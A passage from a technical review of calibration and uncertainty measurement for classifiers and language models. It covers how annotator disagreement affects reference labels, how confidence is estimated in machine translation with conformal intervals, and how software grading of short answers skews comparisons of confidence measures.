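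Fitting a temperature to voted labels makes confidence too high. Suppose that, on a group of similar items, 70% of annotators choose one label and 30% choose another. After voting, every item has the first label. If p is the model's probability for that label, the log loss is −log p, which keeps falling as p approaches 1. Against a random annotator's label, the expected loss is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7. Ambiguous items with voted labels therefore lower the fitted temperature, which raises confidence.

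Tao and colleagues demonstrate the effect in a simulation with three clusters of points. Each outer cluster has one certain label, while points in the middle cluster have one label with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. They trained a small network on the voted labels and then applied temperature scaling with a fitted T of 0.62, which sharpened the probabilities. Voted-label ECE, the usual measure, fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, but true-label ECE rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. If the clusters are equally large, a model that is certain about every point is overconfident by 30 percentage points on a third of the data, which gives a true-label ECE of 10%, so scaling made the network almost as overconfident as it could be.

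Real models behaved somewhat differently. Tao and colleagues tested models on the SNLI and MNLI items of ChaosNLI and on CIFAR-10H, which *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) introduced. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 small, blurry photographs in ten classes, such as cat and bird. The models were initially so overconfident that even scaling with voted labels reduced their true-label ECE, though not by enough.

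| Correction | Labels used to fit it | True-label ECE, CIFAR-10H (ResNet-50) | True-label ECE, ChaosNLI (RoBERTa-Large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5.0% | 27.8% |
| Temperature scaling | Voted labels | 4.3% | 10.6% |
| Temperature scaling | Full label distributions | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| Temperature scaling | One random annotator's label per item | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Temperature scaling | Smoothed voted labels | 1.6% | 4.2% |
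| Dirichlet calibration | Voted labels | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| Dirichlet calibration | Full label distributions | 1.3% | 2.6% |

Dirichlet calibration is much more flexible than a single temperature because it lets each label's score affect the probabilities of all the others. That flexibility made the results slightly worse with voted labels, but with label distributions it cut true-label ECE on the human-labeled data by 71 to 84% compared with ordinary temperature scaling.

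One random label per item worked about as well as the whole distribution for fitting a single temperature, because the fit averages over thousands of items. A dataset with one unfiltered label per item can therefore be better for calibration than one that includes only the most common of five labels. Measuring the error on a particular sentence still takes many labels for it.

Smoothing is for datasets that have only voted labels. It takes the model's average uncertainty about the voted label and spreads that much probability evenly over all the labels. This uses the model's uncertainty as an estimate of human disagreement, so it fails when the two differ. On one set of skin images, smoothing reduced true-label ECE only from 17.0% to 15.5%, because the model's uncertainty was much greater than the disagreement among annotators. The skin-image experiments are also weaker evidence than the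 results on human labels, because their annotators were simulated, with confusion rates that depended on the diagnosis but not on the individual image.

True-label ECE is still an average, so it has the weaknesses of any ECE. One of the corrections in the study adjusts only the top label's probability, moving it to the average human share at that confidence. On ChaosNLI it gave RoBERTa a true-label ECE of 2.7%, a quarter of the figure for ordinary temperature scaling, but its Brier score and log loss against the annotators' labels were both worse. Baan and colleagues insist on checking individual items, which remains useful even with a better reference value.

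Calibrating a model to the label of a randomly chosen annotator generally worsens its calibration to the majority label. Tao and colleagues think this is rarely a problem, because the two labels match wherever annotators agree. But calibration worsens on the disputed posts, where a website that acts on majority labels most needs a forecast.

### When annotators are mistaken

Under both proposals, a model should reproduce the spread of labels, but some of that spread consists of mistakes. ChaosNLI's annotators were only about 92% accurate on the check items, which Nie and colleagues had chosen because more than 95% of people agreed on them. A model could therefore match the label distribution on a perfectly clear sentence by giving a probability of 0.08 to labels that annotators chose by mistake.

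In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate mistakes from real differences in reading. Four annotators relabeled 500 of the MNLI items in ChaosNLI and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons anonymously, including their own. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own reason for it. By this standard, 188 of the 500 items (37.6%) had at least one erroneous label.

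In one item, the price of newspaper inserts "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and annotators judged whether inserts can cost as much as $5. One chose entailment, one chose contradiction and two chose neutral. The first two had misread the item and later rejected their own reasons, which left only neutral, since the text gives no upper limit.

Over all 500 items, the average number of different labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50 when annotators could withdraw their own labels. It fell to 1.28 when a label needed approval from at least two of the other three annotators. Much, but not all, of the disagreement was therefore error. These figures come from four people trained in linguistics, who worked on items that earlier annotators had disputed, so they do not give an error rate for ChaosNLI as a whole. Reading three other people's reasons can also change an annotator's mind about a defensible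 label.

The difference matters for training as well as measurement. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) trains language models toward the label distribution, giving extra weight to the items annotators dispute most. If many of those disputes come from annotators' mistakes, training gives extra weight to those mistakes.

### When the question has an answer

Some disagreements are about facts. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as a measurement of an item's true value, with three sources of error: the item's difficulty, the annotator's lasting tendencies, and the annotator's momentary lapses. They illustrate lasting tendencies with the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures, which an annotator with medical knowledge always marks true and one without it always marks false. For a lapse, they imagine a tired annotator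 who correctly accepts that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then later rejects it.

If 70% of annotators accept the vitamin D claim, its label distribution is 70/30, but its chance of being true is not 0.7. The majority label is correct here, so it is a better reference value than the distribution, which is the opposite of Baan and colleagues' conclusion. If most annotators share a misconception, both reference values are wrong, and collecting more labels only measures the misconception more precisely.

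Natural language inference contains such cases too. Looms are for weaving, not sewing, so a weaver might well call the example of the woman at the loom a contradiction. The near-even split among annotators may therefore reflect what they know about textiles as much as any ambiguity in the sentence.

Whether disagreement is an error also depends on the instructions. Baan and colleagues (2024) draw on a distinction between descriptive labeling, in which annotators give their own views, and prescriptive labeling, in which they all apply one rule. Under a prescriptive scheme, differences between annotators are failures to apply the rule, and a model should not imitate them. Chew and colleagues also allow for tasks on which each person has their own correct answer, such as judging whether a remark is offensive. They offer a statistical check of which description fits a dataset better.

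### Whose disagreement it is

Even when every label is sincere and defensible, the label distribution reflects the particular group of people who gave the labels. The second set of annotators for ChaosNLI closely reproduced the first set's label distributions, but Nie and colleagues had recruited both sets through the same crowdsourcing approach. The close match shows that the measurement is repeatable, but not that lawyers, teenagers or speakers of another dialect would split the same way.

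Baan and colleagues acknowledge that one set of labels may combine the judgments of several populations. Suppose 70% of annotators belong to a group that always finds a joke harmless, and 30% to a group that always finds it offensive. A confidence of 0.7 in "harmless" is calibrated for a random annotator, but it is off by 30 percentage points for everyone in the first group and 70 for everyone in the second. A model that knew which group its user belonged to could do much better, but researchers could detect that improvement only with a dataset that records who gave each label.

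Vote shares also omit how sure each person was. ChaosNLI annotators were told to choose the best category even if they felt uncertain. If all 100 annotators thought "neutral" was 60% likely, all 100 would choose it, and the item would look clear. A 60/40 split could come from two groups who are both certain. The label distribution measures how much people's choices vary, not how uncertain people are on average.

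For now, collecting human labels seems hard to avoid. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compared large language models with much smaller ones trained on many human annotations. The small models predicted disagreement better on several datasets, including every subset of GoEmotions, a set of online comments that people labeled for emotion. The large models did better on two other datasets without any such training.

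### Language models and ambiguous questions

Current language models also differ from human labels most often where humans disagree with one another. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested 13 models on texts from earlier studies. In the studies with more reliable human labels, the models' agreement with a held-out human averaged 0.89 on texts where two humans agreed and 0.66 where they disagreed. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because no single label can match people who choose different ones.

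Open-ended questions raise the same problem, but they have no fixed list of labels. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) studied questions with several right answers, using counts from English Wikipedia in place of annotators' votes. For a question asking for one princess in the film *Frozen*, they found 188 instances supporting Elsa and 91 supporting Anna, so they set the reference distribution at 0.67 and 0.33. They measured a model's error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reference distribution and the model's own. They then tested whether common uncertainty scores, such as the spread of sampled answers, were higher on questions with larger errors. When they compared pairs of ordinary trivia questions with one right answer, the scores were higher for the question with the larger error about 65 to 90% of the time. On the two datasets with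 several right answers, this fell to 49 to 67%, where 50% is chance.

They also prove that no score computed only from the model's probabilities can solve this. Suppose a model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5. Its error is zero if the reference distribution is also half and half, but log 2 if only one answer is right. Any score based only on the model's probabilities must be the same in both cases.

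The proof holds for any reference distribution, but the measured results depend on Wikipedia counts. Counts from other text collections gave similar distributions, which suggests that the counts reflect something stable about written text. It is less clear that a model should match them. Elsa and Anna are both correct answers, so a model that always answers "Elsa" with confidence 1 is perfectly calibrated about whether its answer is correct, yet it has a very large error when measured against the counts.

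Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, count any of the listed right answers as correct and test only whether uncertainty predicts mistakes. It predicts them better on unambiguous questions. How many levels Pac-Man has is an ambiguous question, because a model can defensibly say 256, which is the total, or 21, after which the game stops getting harder. An error predictor based on the spread of sampled answers put the chance of a mistake on this question at 74%. Adding an estimate of the question's ambiguity lowered that to almost zero.

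Across the ambiguous questions, this addition helped most when the predictor used a single weak uncertainty score. When the predictor combined six scores, the gain was small, from 0.555 to 0.571 for one Qwen model, on a scale where 0 is random rejection of answers and 1 is perfect. The estimates of ambiguity are also unreliable. The estimated chance of being ambiguous was 53% for the Pac-Man question and 44% for a question about the number of lines in a sonnet, which has one standard answer.

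## Machine translation

Most sentences have many correct translations. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) points out that a translation can be more or less literal, and that the translator may have to choose a gender or tense that the source sentence leaves open. A translation system can therefore be unsure which wording to choose even when every candidate is correct. A probability of 0.5 for the chosen option on an exam means doubt about the answer, but in a translation it may reflect only a choice between synonyms.

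### Competition between wordings

Dinh and Niehues (2026), in *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity*, trace the problem to training. Suppose the German sentence "Ich werde anfangen" occurs twice in the training data, once translated as "I will begin" and once as "I will start". After "I will", "begin" counts as the only right word in the first example and as a wrong word in the second. As with annotators who split over a label, log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the split, here 0.5 for each word. The model cannot give both words a high probability, because its probabilities for the next token must add up to 1. Researchers call this surface form competition.

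A probability of 0.5 is exactly right as a forecast of the word that a randomly chosen translator will write, but it is 50 percentage points too low as an estimate of whether "begin" is a correct translation. The oracle in the ChaosNLI experiment had a high ECE for a similar reason, since it forecast one annotator's label while ECE measured accuracy against the majority vote.

The splitting compounds over a whole sentence. Ott and colleagues drew 10,000 translations of each sentence from an English–French model, and together these covered only 24.9% of the total probability. Yet the model translated well. In a blind comparison, professional translators preferred its output 46% of the time and the human translation 42% of the time.

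A model can also assign high token probabilities to output that is not a translation. In 1 to 2% of the training pairs, the supposed translation was a copy of the source sentence. The model learned to give copying a low probability at the start of a sentence, but once it had copied about three tokens, it continued copying with near certainty.

Dinh and Niehues add a second output layer that scores each token separately, so "begin" and "start" can both score high. During training, the layer learns to score the reference word high and ten other words low. The ten exclude words to which the original model gave unusually high probability, because these may be valid alternatives. For English–German translations by Tower, a 7-billion-parameter model, the correlation between confidence and quality rose from 0.15 to 0.47. Another automatic system, not people, scored the translations for quality.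 The higher correlation is evidence of better discrimination but not of better calibration.

### What counts as a correct translation

Evaluators have four main reference values for translations.

| Reference value | What counts as correct | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| One human translation | Wording close to that translation | Penalizes other correct wordings |
| Edit distance from that translation | Words that need no change to match it | Labels synonyms as errors |
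| Error spans | Words that the annotator left unmarked | Depends on the annotator's strictness and attention |
| Human quality scores | A high score for the whole passage | Does not show which words are wrong |

The older automatic scores BLEU and chrF compare a translation with a human one by counting shared words or character sequences. Edit distance uses the same comparison to label each word. The usual version, Translation Edit Rate, finds the fewest edits needed to turn the system's output into the human translation and counts every word that has to change as wrong. If the system writes "I will begin" and the human translation is "I will start", "begin" is counted as an error. Measured against many such labels, a system that is correctly almost certain of "begin" looks overconfident, while a confidence of 0.5 looks well calibrated.

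Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) warn in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* that labels made this way do not reliably match human ones. They recommend human annotation even for languages where it is scarce. A middle course is to have a professional correct the system's output and count the changed words as errors. The corrected text stays close to the system's wording, but editors also change some words only because they prefer others.

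People mark error spans by comparing the translation with the source and highlighting what is wrong. In the most detailed scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained annotators give each error a category and a severity. A formula then converts the errors into a score, typically subtracting 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simpler scheme, ESA. Annotators mark each problem as minor or major, use a special tag for omissions, and then score the whole passage from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first is meant to help annotators score more carefully.

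One of their examples shows why error spans are an awkward reference value for individual words. A system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" into German using a verb that means to type something in. The correct meaning also needs a different auxiliary verb in German, so the annotator marked two separate words for one mistake. The passage still scored 70 out of 100. A word-level calibration test would count two errors, while a test based on the quality score would treat the passage as a moderately good translation.

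### How far annotators agree about errors

Kocmi and colleagues had two groups of annotators apply ESA to the same English–German translations. One group marked an average of 0.45 errors per passage and the other marked 1.00. Two groups using MQM differed even more, marking 0.53 errors per passage in the new study and 3.37 in an earlier evaluation of the same texts.

Differences of this size can reverse a conclusion about calibration. Suppose a passage has 50 words and each marked error covers two words. With 0.53 errors per passage, about 98% of the words count as correct, but with 3.37 errors, only about 87% do. A model with a mean confidence of 0.90 is then underconfident by 8 points according to the first group and overconfident by about 3 according to the second.

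Annotators do not agree closely with themselves either. When MQM annotators repeated the task two months later, only 29% of the errors they marked overlapped with ones they had marked before. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a likely reason, which is that annotators miss many errors on the first pass. When professional annotators revised their own earlier markings, for every 100 errors already marked they deleted about 10 and added 30 in Chinese–English translations and 41 in English–German ones. An unmarked word may therefore contain an error that the annotator overlooked.

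Revision somewhat increased agreement between different annotators. Riley and colleagues measured agreement with F1, which is 0 when two sets of markings share nothing and 1 when they are identical. F1 was 0.31–0.35 for unrevised annotations and 0.36–0.39 when both sets had been revised. They take this as evidence of better quality, but note that ground truth is hard to define in human evaluation. Revision also risks leaving false errors in place. When the researchers planted false errors in some texts, annotators left 13% of them unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German.

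Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) extended the comparison to many more languages in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*. They counted two marked errors as matching if the errors shared at least one character. Even so, F1 between human annotators was only 0.51 on MQM data from 2023 and 0.45 on ESA data from 2025. In nearly all language pairs, agreement on the overall scores was also below 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. Almaghout and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold may be too strict for such a subjective task, but agreement for English–Maasai was very low by any standard.

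English to Egyptian Arabic was an exception, with human agreement above 0.90. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. The instructions told annotators to score the wrong variety zero, and they did so consistently. The four language models in the study had the same instruction but gave these translations high scores because the meaning was accurate. A confidence of 0.95 in such a translation would be about right if the standard were accuracy of meaning, but far too high for a client who asked for Egyptian Arabic.

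More annotators make comparisons between confidence measures more reliable. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) used texts that six professional editors had each corrected separately. With one editor's changes as the reference, the margins of error for the best measures largely overlapped, so the ranking could depend on which editor was chosen. The measures also correlated better with the number of editors who changed a word than with any single editor's changes, which suggests that part of a model's apparent failure to detect errors comes from one editor's preferences.

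### Asking for confidence in each word

A low token probability can reflect doubt about correctness or competition between synonyms, so Marashian and colleagues tested whether a model's stated confidence works better. They used translations from English into Chinese, Czech, Hindi, Japanese and Russian by two open models, Aya23 and Llama3-70B. As ground truth, they used ESA error spans from the 2024 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), counting every token in a marked span as wrong. For each model and language, they used 100 passages to choose settings and 534 for the test.

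The models were asked for their confidence in five ways. The simplest was to request a list of the parts of the translation that the model was not confident about. In two others, the model rated each word, either with a number from 0 to 1 or with one of six phrases from "very uncertain" to "very certain". The last two used the same scales for tokens instead of words. The comparison methods used the token's probability and the entropy of the model's predictions at that point. The table gives averages over the five languages. F1 here measures how well each method finds the wrong tokens, and random guessing scores 0.04 for Aya23 and 0.06 for Llama3-70B.

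| Source of confidence | ECE, Aya23 | ECE, Llama3-70B | F1, Aya23 | F1, Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Normalized entropy | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| List of doubtful parts | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Number for each word | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Phrase for each word | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Number for each token | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
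| Phrase for each token | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

Average ECE ranges from 0.05 to 0.48, but much of this variation comes from how each method expresses confidence. The list allows only a confidence of 0 or 1, so its ECE is the share of tokens it misjudges, about a third. The researchers assigned the phrases values in steps of 0.2, and a different assignment would give a different ECE. The numerical answers were hardly more precise than the phrases, because both models always answered in multiples of 0.1.

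Entropy's scale probably lowers its ECE. Researchers usually normalize entropy by dividing it by its largest possible value, which is about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. An even choice between "begin" and "start" has an entropy of 1 bit, so the resulting confidence is 1 − 1/17, or 0.94, compared with a token probability of 0.5. Nearly all confidences are then close to 1, which suits a task where nearly all words are correct. In Sarti and colleagues' version of the Aya23 data, which also covers a sixth language pair, annotators marked only about 5% of tokens as errors, so even a constant confidence of 0.95 would have an ECE near zero.

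No method was good at finding errors, and none was consistently the best. Rating each word with a phrase worked best for Llama3-70B in four of the five languages, but for Aya23 it was the worst method apart from guessing. Where Llama3-70B's confidences were miscalibrated, they were too low, whereas most exam studies found overconfidence. Some of this apparent underconfidence may come from errors that annotators missed, since missed errors inflate the model's measured accuracy.

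Stated confidence and token probability were also barely correlated. Their average rank correlation was between −0.07 and 0.16, depending on the method and model, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. The results for entropy were nearly the same. If two signals find errors about equally well but barely correlate, they may be finding different errors, and combining them could work better than using either alone. Marashian and colleagues did not test that. To avoid biasing the ratings, they also did not tell each model that the translations were its own, so the stated confidence is closer to a reviewer's opinion of a text than to a translator's account of their own doubts while translating.

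### How much translations should vary

Another way to judge a model's uncertainty is to compare how much its translations vary with how much people's do. In *What Comes Next?*, Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) used 500 English sentences for which Ott and colleagues had collected ten additional German translations, each by a different person. They drew ten translations of each sentence from a translation model, calculated the average distance between pairs of them, and subtracted the corresponding average for the human translations.

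They measured distance in wording, grammar and meaning. The wording distance between two texts is the share of their combined words that have no match in the other text. For example, "vorsichtig reagiert" and "zurückhaltend reagiert" both translate "reacted cautiously". Two of their four words have no match, so the distance is 0.5. Ten people translated this phrase in six different ways, while all ten of the model's samples contained "vorsichtig reagiert".

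The example is typical of the translation model, whose translations varied much less than people's did. A model for simplifying sentences also produced too little variation, but the gap was smaller. In story writing and conversation, models' outputs varied somewhat too much. In one dialogue, a speaker says he has to take a business call. The model's replies included "You don't need a business call. You need a friend", while all five human replies were short variations on "Sure, go ahead".

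The result for translation seems to conflict with Ott and colleagues' conclusion that translation models spread their probability too widely, but the two studies tested different models and measured different things. A model can spread its probability over thousands of sentences that differ only in a comma or an article. Each complete sentence then has a tiny probability, even if the model uses the same phrase for "reacted cautiously" every time.

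A model that varies less than human translators is not necessarily at fault. "Vorsichtig reagiert" is correct, so a model that always writes it makes no mistake, just as one that always names Elsa answers the *Frozen* question correctly. Giulianelli and colleagues accept that the right amount of variation for an application may differ from the human amount. Measured human variation also depends on how researchers collect the translations. One person asked for several versions may make them artificially different, while several people working alone may all write the first version that comes to mind.

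### Calibration of expected usefulness

Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, evaluate calibration without labeling translations right or wrong. They use a utility, which scores how useful a generated text is when some other text is the correct response. The model's expected utility for a translation is the translation's average score against samples from the model, which stand in for the possible correct responses. The realized utility is the translation's score against a human translation. The model is calibrated if, among translations with the same expected utility, the average realized utility equals that expected utility.

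Suppose a model assigns an expected utility of 0.70 to each translation in a group, but the translations score 0.55 on average against human translations. The model is overconfident by 0.15 on that group, and averaging such gaps over all groups gives a generalized ECE. If the utility is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for anything else, this is the ordinary ECE, as computed on an exam.

Wang and Holmes tested the definition on translation from English into Tamil and Kurdish, using 500 sentences per language and chrF as the utility. The average error was 0.303 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.104 for GPT-4o mini and 0.083 for GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

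The definition is general, but the results depend on the utility. Because chrF compares character sequences, it penalizes correct translations that use different words from the human one. If a model's samples all say "vorsichtig reagiert", that phrase has a high expected utility. If the human translator wrote "zurückhaltend reagiert", the realized utility is lower and the model looks overconfident. Token probabilities can make the model look underconfident about the same correct translation. With a utility based on meaning, the model could be well calibrated.

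### Intervals around a quality score

Many users need to know how good a whole translation is, for instance to decide whether a person should revise it. Systems such as COMET predict the quality score a human would give. A single predicted score does not show how far off it may be, so researchers add an interval meant to contain the human score a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%. The interval's coverage is the percentage of cases in which it does, and it should match the chosen percentage just as the accuracy of answers should match the confidence assigned to them.

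Split conformal prediction adjusts the intervals of any predictor so that they reach the chosen coverage. Zerva and Martins (2023), in *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation*, applied it to COMET in four steps:

1. Take a trained predictor that gives each translation a predicted score and a rough estimate of its own uncertainty.
2. Collect translations with human scores that the predictor did not see in training, called the calibration set. For each, divide the absolute difference between the human and predicted scores by the estimated uncertainty.
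3. Sort these ratios. With n translations and a target coverage of 1 − α, select the ratio whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new translation, multiply its estimated uncertainty by the selected ratio. The interval extends that far above and below the predicted score.

With 99 translations in the calibration set and a target of 90%, the selected ratio is the 90th smallest. If that ratio is 1.5, the interval for a new translation with a predicted score of 0.2 and an estimated uncertainty of 0.4 extends 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 on either side of the score, from −0.4 to 0.8.

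The method works because the new translation's ratio is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks among the others. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the interval contains the human score. In general, the coverage is at least 1 − α and at most 1/(n + 1) higher, provided there are no ties. The predictor can be poor, and the scores can have any distribution. The method requires only exchangeability, meaning that the order of the old and new translations carries no information. A change in the type of text or in the annotators would violate this condition.

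Zerva and Martins trained COMET on human scores from 2017 to 2019 and tested it on 16 language pairs from 2020. They tried several ways to estimate its uncertainty, with a target coverage of 90%. Scores are in standard deviations because the researchers put each annotator's scores on a common scale.

| Estimate of uncertainty | Original coverage | Coverage after minimizing ECE | Coverage after conformal prediction | Average final width |
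|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over 100 runs with random parts of the model switched off (MC dropout) | 24% | 67% | 90% | 2.6 |
| Spread over five separately trained models | 29% | 66% | 91% | 3.1 |
| Variance predicted along with the score | 82% | 68% | 90% | 2.3 |
| Error predicted by a second model | 86% | 66% | 90% | 2.5 |
| Predicted percentiles | 79% | 69% | 91% | 2.4 |

The ECE column shows that calibration on average can be the wrong goal. For intervals, ECE averages the gap between target and actual coverage across many targets, from low to high. Minimizing ECE reduced the average gap but left coverage at the 90% target below 70%, and made it worse for three of the methods.

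The final intervals achieve the target coverage but are very wide. If the scores followed a normal distribution, an interval that ignored the translation and always spanned the middle 90% of scores would be about 3.3 standard deviations wide. The best method's intervals are only about 30% narrower. Even a perfect measure of quality would need wide intervals, because they have to contain one person's score, and people often score the same translation differently. In Kocmi and colleagues' study, scores from two groups of annotators had a correlation of only 0.48.

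The 90% is also an average over all translations. With MC dropout, coverage was 95 to 98% for each of the seven language pairs from English into another language, but only 81 to 89% for each of the nine pairs into English. The intervals were therefore too narrow for translations into English and wider than necessary for the rest. The imbalance reversed when the model predicted its own variance, with average coverage of about 90% into English and 88% out of it.

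Zerva and Martins corrected the imbalance by applying steps 2 and 3 to each language pair separately, giving each its own ratio. Coverage was then between 88% and 92% for every pair and method. The correction needs enough human scores for each pair, which are hard to get for languages with few annotators.

The intervals were least reliable for bad translations. When the human score was at least 1.5 standard deviations below average, coverage with MC dropout fell below 50%. A warning matters most for these translations, because a user who sees a narrow interval around a decent score has no reason to send the text to a reviser.

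A separate ratio for each quality level helped, but coverage for the worst translations stayed far below 90%. The method has to choose the ratio from the predicted score because the true quality of a new translation is unknown. A bad translation that COMET scores as average therefore gets the ratio for average translations. Selecting translations with low human scores also selects those whose predicted scores were too high. Sorting exam questions by true difficulty had a similar effect, making a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident on the hard ones. Some of the shortfall would therefore remain even with an ideal predictor. Coverage for a language pair, by contrast, can be corrected in advance because the pair is known before the translation is scored.

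## Short written answers

A factual question such as "What is the capital of France?" usually has one right answer, but a model that writes freely can word it in many ways. Before evaluators can measure calibration, they need a correctness function, which is a rule or model that labels each answer correct or incorrect. People can do this well, but they are slow and expensive. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 61 used software to judge correctness. Only 14 of those 61 checked the software against human judgments.

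### How software marks an answer

Most correctness functions compare the model's answer with a reference answer from the dataset. ROUGE-L, a common word-overlap score, finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. Recall divides the length of that series by the number of words in the reference, and precision divides it by the number of words in the model's answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and evaluators typically count an answer as correct if its F1 is above a cut-off such as 0.3 or 0.5.

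Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris". Recall is 1 and precision is 1/6, so F1 is 0.29 and the correct answer fails. If the reference is "Roberta Flack", the wrong answer "Roberta Smith" has an F1 of 0.5. No single F1 cut-off accepts the first answer and rejects the second. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) adds that the right cut-off may depend on how wordy the model is and how brief the references are.

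BLEU, the translation score, has a worse problem with short answers. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer et al., 2025) reports that a widely used implementation returns zero whenever either the answer or the reference has fewer than four words. Most reference answers in the common datasets have one or two words, so "Paris" is marked wrong even when the reference is "Paris".

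Other correctness functions try to compare meanings. Embedding similarity uses a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, then measures how close the two lists are and again applies a cut-off. An evaluator can also use a language model as a judge, showing it the question, the reference answer and the answer being graded, and asking whether the two answers mean the same thing.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared these functions with four human annotators on 450 answers. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. AlignScore is a small model trained to check whether one text is consistent with another.

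| Correctness function | Cut-off | Agreement with each annotator |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 |
| Embedding similarity (SentenceBERT) | 0.9 | 0 |
| Embedding similarity (SentenceBERT) | 0.4 | 0.47–0.50 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 1.0 | 0.71–0.75 |
| AlignScore | 0.5 | 0.82–0.87 |
| Language model as judge | None | 0.80–0.85 |
| Another annotator | None | 0.83–0.86 |

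The judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. The zeros come from cut-offs so strict that almost every answer fails, which happens easily here because the model was told to answer in a full sentence. Recall avoids that problem, but an answer that lists several alternatives, such as "Paris, Lyon or Marseille", would also pass.

All 450 answers came from one Qwen model, and the judge was a larger Qwen model, so the agreement might be lower for answers from other companies' models. But agreement was high in a smaller check in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), where a Llama judge disagreed with a human on fewer than 6 of 100 answers from a Mistral model.

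### How the choice changes the results

Researchers mostly use these marks to compare confidence measures, such as token probability, agreement among samples or a number the model states. They usually rank the measures by AUROC, the probability that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the ranking depends heavily on the correctness function, and that judges produce different rankings from most word-overlap scores.

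They then tested how far a researcher could exploit this. For each of 14 measures, they picked the correctness function and settings that made it look best, and compared the result with an average over several judges. One measure, which uses the probability of the least likely token as the confidence in the whole answer, ranked among the top three in 12.5% of cases with the judges and 50% with the most favorable function. Even answer length, included as a crude baseline, rose from 31% to 56%. Only one of the 14 measures did not improve.

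Changing the cut-off for counting an answer as correct can change which confidence measure looks best. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with ROUGE-L as the correctness function. The probability of the whole answer looked worse than the other measures when the cut-off was below 0.2, and better than all of them when it was above 0.8. Two researchers who take their cut-offs from different earlier papers can therefore favour different measures without intending to mislead.

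The grading method can affect other conclusions too. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer is correct. Probes get worse on data unlike their training data. One probe's decline looked milder when answers were graded by a language model than when they were graded by ROUGE-L, exact matching or AlignScore.

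Ilia and Aziz used human marks to find out which confidence measures are ranked too low when the correctness function is poor. They had people mark the answers of four small models to three sets of 100 questions, then ranked seven confidence measures for each of the 12 combinations of model and question set. The measure that was best according to the human marks had an average rank of 1.7 under correctness functions that agreed well with people, but 4.4 under those that agreed poorly, which is slightly worse than the 4 expected from a random order.

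The drop was very uneven. In three combinations, the best measure was the probability of the answer itself, with or without an adjustment for length, and its average rank was still 1.6 under the poor functions. In the other nine, the best measure's average rank fell to 5.3. Some decline is to be expected, because each combination had only 100 questions and chance probably helped the best measure a little. But chance would not explain why answer probability dropped so much less than the other measures.

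### Random marking errors

Some marking errors are random. A judge may accept an answer on one run and reject it on the next, because it too samples its output. Ielanskyi and colleagues worked out how such errors affect AUROC. If each mark has a probability p of being flipped, then

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p.

With 10% random errors, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.80 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.74. To see why, take one answer marked correct and one marked wrong:

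- Both marks are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The correct answer then has the higher confidence 80% of the time.
- Exactly one mark is wrong with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The two answers are then both correct or both wrong, so either is equally likely to have the higher confidence.
- Both marks are wrong with probability 0.01. The order is then reversed, and the answer marked correct has the higher confidence only 20% of the time.

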